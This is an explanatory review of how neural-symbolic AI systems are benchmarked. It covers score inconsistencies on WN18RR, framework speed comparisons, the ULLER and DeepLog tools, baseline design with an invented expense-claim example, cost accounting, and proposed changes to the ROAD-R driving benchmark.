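WN18RR is a standard test of knowledge base completion. It contains relations between word meanings from the WordNet database, for example that a poodle is a kind of dog. A system receives an incomplete fact, such as (poodle, is a kind of, ?), and ranks the possible answers.

Delvecchio and colleagues found that papers reported substantially different WN18RR scores for the same neural baselines. If a baseline's score depends on who ran it, a new system can beat the baseline in one paper and lose to it in another, even though neither system has changed.

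The survey gives no single cause for the inconsistencies, but it mentions reproducibility problems with random sampling, such as the choice of negative examples. WN18RR lists only true statements, but training also needs false ones, so a program makes them by replacing a word in a true statement. "A poodle is a kind of cat" is harder to reject than "a poodle is a kind of teapot", so the choice of replacement affects what the system learns.

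Sampling the wrong answers used in a test can also distort scores. Suppose there are 40,000 possible answers, and a system always ranks the right one above 99.9% of the others. About 40 wrong answers still rank higher, so the right one misses the top ten. If a researcher saves time by comparing the right answer with only 50 wrong ones drawn at random, it comes first about 95% of the time. A common score for this task, how often the right answer appears in the top ten, would rise from about zero to nearly 100% without any change to the system.

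The test set also complicates comparison because it omits inverse relations. When a data set contains both "dog includes poodle" and "poodle is a kind of dog", a system can infer one from the other with a trivial rule. Omitting such pairs makes the test harder but also changes which systems do well. Delvecchio and colleagues attribute the uneven results of DFORL, a rule learner, to this omission and say that NCRL, which builds rules from chains of relations, handles it better.

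Datasets like WN18RR usually come without explicit rules, so researchers extract some with a separate program, such as AMIE or DRUM. Manhaeve and colleagues note that the extracted rules often differ greatly, which makes results hard to compare even on the same data. A system's score then depends partly on the program that extracted the rules.

A good ranking also does not show that the answers are logically possible. A system could rank both "a poodle is a kind of dog" and "a dog is a kind of poodle" highly. Loesch and colleagues find that researchers test logical correctness too little. Benchmarks such as OWL2Bench do test deduction from formal definitions, but studies typically use either these or ranking benchmarks, not both.

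Authors can avoid most of these problems by rerunning every baseline themselves and publishing the rules, the negative examples and the scoring program.

### Several systems on the same tasks

Few studies have run several systems side by side. *An Experimental Overview of Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Vermeulen, Manhaeve and Marra, 2023) compared several on distant supervision and structured prediction. Those based on probabilistic logic programming did best.

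Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, programmed four small tasks in DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS, a Python framework that treats knowledge mainly as constraints on a graph of concepts. Besides MNIST addition, the tasks were:

- **People and places.** Random lists of numbers stand for three people and three places. The system learns who is a real person and who works where, but the labels cover only combined statements.
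- **Number lists.** The system decides whether two lists of numbers meet a combined condition, for example that the first list has a positive sum and both lists start with the same sign.
- **Shapes.** The question about each of 2,000 generated pictures is whether a red shape is above a blue circle.

The table gives the training time per example in milliseconds, with memory in megabytes in brackets:

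| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop | DomiKnowS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST addition | 5.8 (740) | 6.5 (581) | 37.7 (574) |
| People and places | 20.7 (3,767) | 1.5 (297) | 14.9 (577) |
| Number lists | 5.5 (1,588) | 0.9 (345) | 77.5 (1,039) |
| Shapes | 755.1 (1,346) | 13.2 (768) | 81.0 (1,413) |

DeepProbLog was the fastest system on MNIST addition but 57 times slower than Scallop on the shapes task. One pass through the 1,000 training pictures would take DeepProbLog almost 13 minutes, compared with 13 seconds for Scallop. LEFT, which was built only for questions about images, needed 6.2 milliseconds per picture. Testing only on MNIST addition, the field's most popular task, would not have shown these differences in speed.

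However, Sinha and colleagues do not report accuracy. Scallop can save time by keeping only the most likely proofs, while DeepProbLog computes exact probabilities, so we can't tell from these times how much accuracy, if any, Scallop loses for its extra speed.

Their account of ease of use is more informative. With DeepProbLog, the programmer has to convert raw data into logical queries by hand. On the number lists, DeepProbLog needed eight definitions, one for each combination of conditions. Scallop needed one general definition, but the programmer had to connect it to the networks by hand. DomiKnowS has built-in components for loading data and can use labels for any concept, but the programmer also had to write out every possible query in advance. These are the researchers' own judgements, and one of the researchers, Parisa Kordjamshidi, helped develop DomiKnowS. A stronger test would time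 programmers who are new to all three systems.

### One set of rules, many systems

Much of this work is rewriting the same task for each system. Ferrante, Forti and Soldani find in *An Overview of Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks for Software Development* that the available frameworks are so fragmented that developers struggle to compare them systematically. Two projects try to reduce the duplication.

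*ULLER* (van Krieken et al., 2024) proposes a common language for rules. An engineer would write "stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian" once, and a compiler would translate it for each system. The systems would still interpret the rule in their own ways, for example with probabilities or fuzzy truth values, but differences in their results could no longer come from how someone wrote the rule.

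That works only if the language separates what a rule means from how a program computes it. *NeSyCat* (2026) criticises ULLER for including sampling in two places in its definitions. The number of samples would then be part of the rule's meaning, although it is a choice about computing time.

DeepLog works at a lower level. It represents different systems as circuits of simple operations and runs them all on a GPU with the same software. According to Derkinderen and colleagues, only a few lines of code separate a DeepProbLog-style system from one that uses the semantic loss. They used it to compare four kinds of logic on recognising valid 4-by-4 Sudoku grids of handwritten digits. The figures are medians of ten runs:

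| Logic | Average precision | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 99.71% | 54 seconds |
| Gödel | 99.23% | 44 seconds |
| Product | 99.69% | 115 seconds |
| Łukasiewicz | 50.00% | 9 seconds |

Derkinderen and colleagues compared four logics using the same data, circuits and training method, which is rare in this field. Product logic took twice as long as exact probabilities to reach the same precision, although fuzzy logic is supposed to save computation. Łukasiewicz logic learned nothing, probably because of its vanishing gradients, and its time was short only because training stopped early. The researchers present these results as a demonstration, not a final verdict on the four logics.

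Derkinderen and colleagues, who developed DeepLog, expect any attempt at a common high-level language to fail because researchers in knowledge representation never agreed on one. ULLER is such an attempt, although Robin Manhaeve is an author of both the ULLER and DeepLog papers. Participants in the November 2025 Dagstuhl seminar regarded the two tools as complementary, with ULLER for stating knowledge and DeepLog for computing with it.

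Good software may not be enough to attract users. Thanapalasingam and colleagues report that seminar participants also discussed Pylon, an earlier framework for training networks with constraints, which struggled to find users despite its capabilities. Participants worried that the field keeps reinventing tools that never attract enough users, and compared this with the slow uptake of Semantic Web technology. Pylon's ideas did survive in DomiKnowS, which includes a training method from Pylon. ULLER and DeepLog also risk finding too few users. As a modest first step, benchmark designers could publish their rules in a standard format, which would help even people who use neither tool.

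### Baselines for a new result

Ott and colleagues distinguish two things a benchmark can measure: how well systems can do a task, and how much combining neural and symbolic parts helps. A new result needs different baselines for each.

| Baseline | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| A plain network with the same data | The total benefit of adding symbols and rules |
| The rules applied to perfect concepts | Errors in the rules, as opposed to errors in perception |
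| The system with its rules removed | The benefit of the rules, as opposed to the rest of the design |
| The system with its rules scrambled | The benefit of what the rules state, as opposed to having any rules |
| A current general model, with and without tools | Whether the task needs a special system, and what tools add |

The plain network should have about as many weights as the full system and receive as much tuning. Ott and colleagues recommend reporting the number of trainable weights for this reason. The two should also be compared on several amounts of data. Delvecchio and colleagues describe a conversation-analysis system whose rules helped when labels were scarce, but a simpler network overtook it as labels increased.

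Removing the rules is easy when they are only a penalty in the loss. A system like DeepProbLog cannot produce an answer without them, so the researcher must replace them with a small trainable layer. To scramble the rules, a program keeps each rule's form but swaps its concepts, for example turning "if red light, stop" into "if green light, stop". The scrambled baseline matters because some gains have little to do with logic. With 100 labelled MNIST digits, a simple penalty on indecisive outputs produced most of the semantic loss's gain.

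The general model should be one that people could use today. The researcher should record its version, prompt and tools, and test it on unpublished cases.

### An invented example

Suppose a team builds a system to check photographed expense claims. A network reads the amounts, dates and categories, and 30 hand-written company rules turn them into "accept" or "reject". The training labels give only the decision. All the numbers here are made up, and each is an average over several training runs or repeated attempts on 2,000 test claims:

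| System | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| New system | 91% |
| Plain network | 84% |
| Rules removed (small trainable layer instead) | 86% |
| Rules scrambled | 88% |
| Original rules with perfect concepts | 93% |
| General model without tools | 90% |
| General model with tools | 95% |

Adding the rules improves accuracy by seven percentage points in the first two rows. With 2,000 claims, chance rarely produces a gap of more than about two points, so the improvement is real. But only three of the seven points depend on what the rules state, because the system still gets 88% right when its rules are nonsense. The network has apparently learned wrong concepts that happen to produce the right decisions under the wrong rules, which is a reasoning shortcut. The team has to measure the concepts directly before anyone relies on the system's explanations.

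Even with perfect concepts, the rules get 7% of claims wrong, so better reading could raise accuracy by only two percentage points. The team would gain more by asking the accounts department which rules are missing.

The general model with tools does better than the rules do with perfect concepts, so it must use something the rules leave out, perhaps general knowledge about expenses. Without tools, it performs as well as the new system. The team can claim that its rules helped somewhat, but not that the task needs a neural-symbolic system. The team's best argument for the system would then be a lower cost.

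### What a system costs

Say the general model with tools costs $40 per 1,000 claims and the new system costs $1. Writing its rules took 60 hours at $50 an hour, or $3,000, which the company recovers after about 77,000 claims. But the new system makes 40 more mistakes per 1,000 claims. If each mistake costs more than about $1 to fix, the general model is cheaper at any volume.

Few papers contain enough information for such a calculation. Sinha and colleagues report training time per example, but one system may need more examples or more passes through them, so the total time to reach a stated score is more useful. That total should include compiling the rules, failed runs and the search for good settings. Time per prediction should be reported separately, since some systems reason only during training and others reason for every answer.

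Energy is power multiplied by time. A graphics card that draws 300 watts for 54 seconds uses 4.5 watt-hours, so trying 100 settings, with one such run for each, uses 450 watt-hours. Manhaeve and colleagues point to recent benchmarks that already measure energy, both for choosing hardware and for calculating with lower numerical precision.

Researchers most easily overlook the work of writing rules, because MNIST addition needs only a single line. A fair comparison would report the hours engineers and experts spent writing, testing and correcting the rules alongside the hours spent labelling data. Sinha and colleagues add data preparation, which most frameworks leave to the user. They expect language models to take over part of the rule writing, but someone would then have to spend time checking the models' translations into rules.

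### Realism and control

The organisers of the November 2025 seminar want benchmarks that include incomplete rules and larger problems, and that score rule violations and the correctness of the reasoning. One working group also wanted small data sets, unfamiliar test data and a low tolerance for error, because mistakes in aerospace or finance are expensive. Another wanted each benchmark to specify how researchers measure and report results, including trade-offs (Thanapalasingam and colleagues).

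ROAD-R, the collection of driving videos, is an existing applied benchmark that meets some of these demands. Its images are real, the problem is large, and its constraints are incomplete, covering only a small part of what a driver knows. But the researchers dropped any constraint that conflicted with a label, and real rules are not always so consistent with the data. The main score also ignores danger, giving a missed pedestrian in front of the car no more weight than one on a distant pavement.

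Generated tasks give researchers control that such videos lack. On ROAD-R, even the best method raised the average score by less than one point, and it is hard to say why. The constraints may rule out few of the networks' mistakes, or the networks may miss too many objects for any rule to help. With a generator, a researcher could vary separately how many mistakes the constraints rule out and how many objects the networks miss.

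Some of that control is possible on real data too. A designer could give systems a random quarter, half or three quarters of ROAD-R's constraints and measure how quickly the benefit shrinks. Restoring the dropped constraints would show how systems handle rules that conflict with some labels, and swapping labels within the constraints would provide the scrambled baseline. The choice of constraints should also be tested, since the seminar's robotics group reported that adding only the constraints a system is likely to break works better than imposing all of them.

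These changes would make ROAD-R a better test of reasoning without the expense of filming and annotating new videos, because they affect only the rules. Designers still need a generator to add glare to a scene or move a pedestrian closer to the car.
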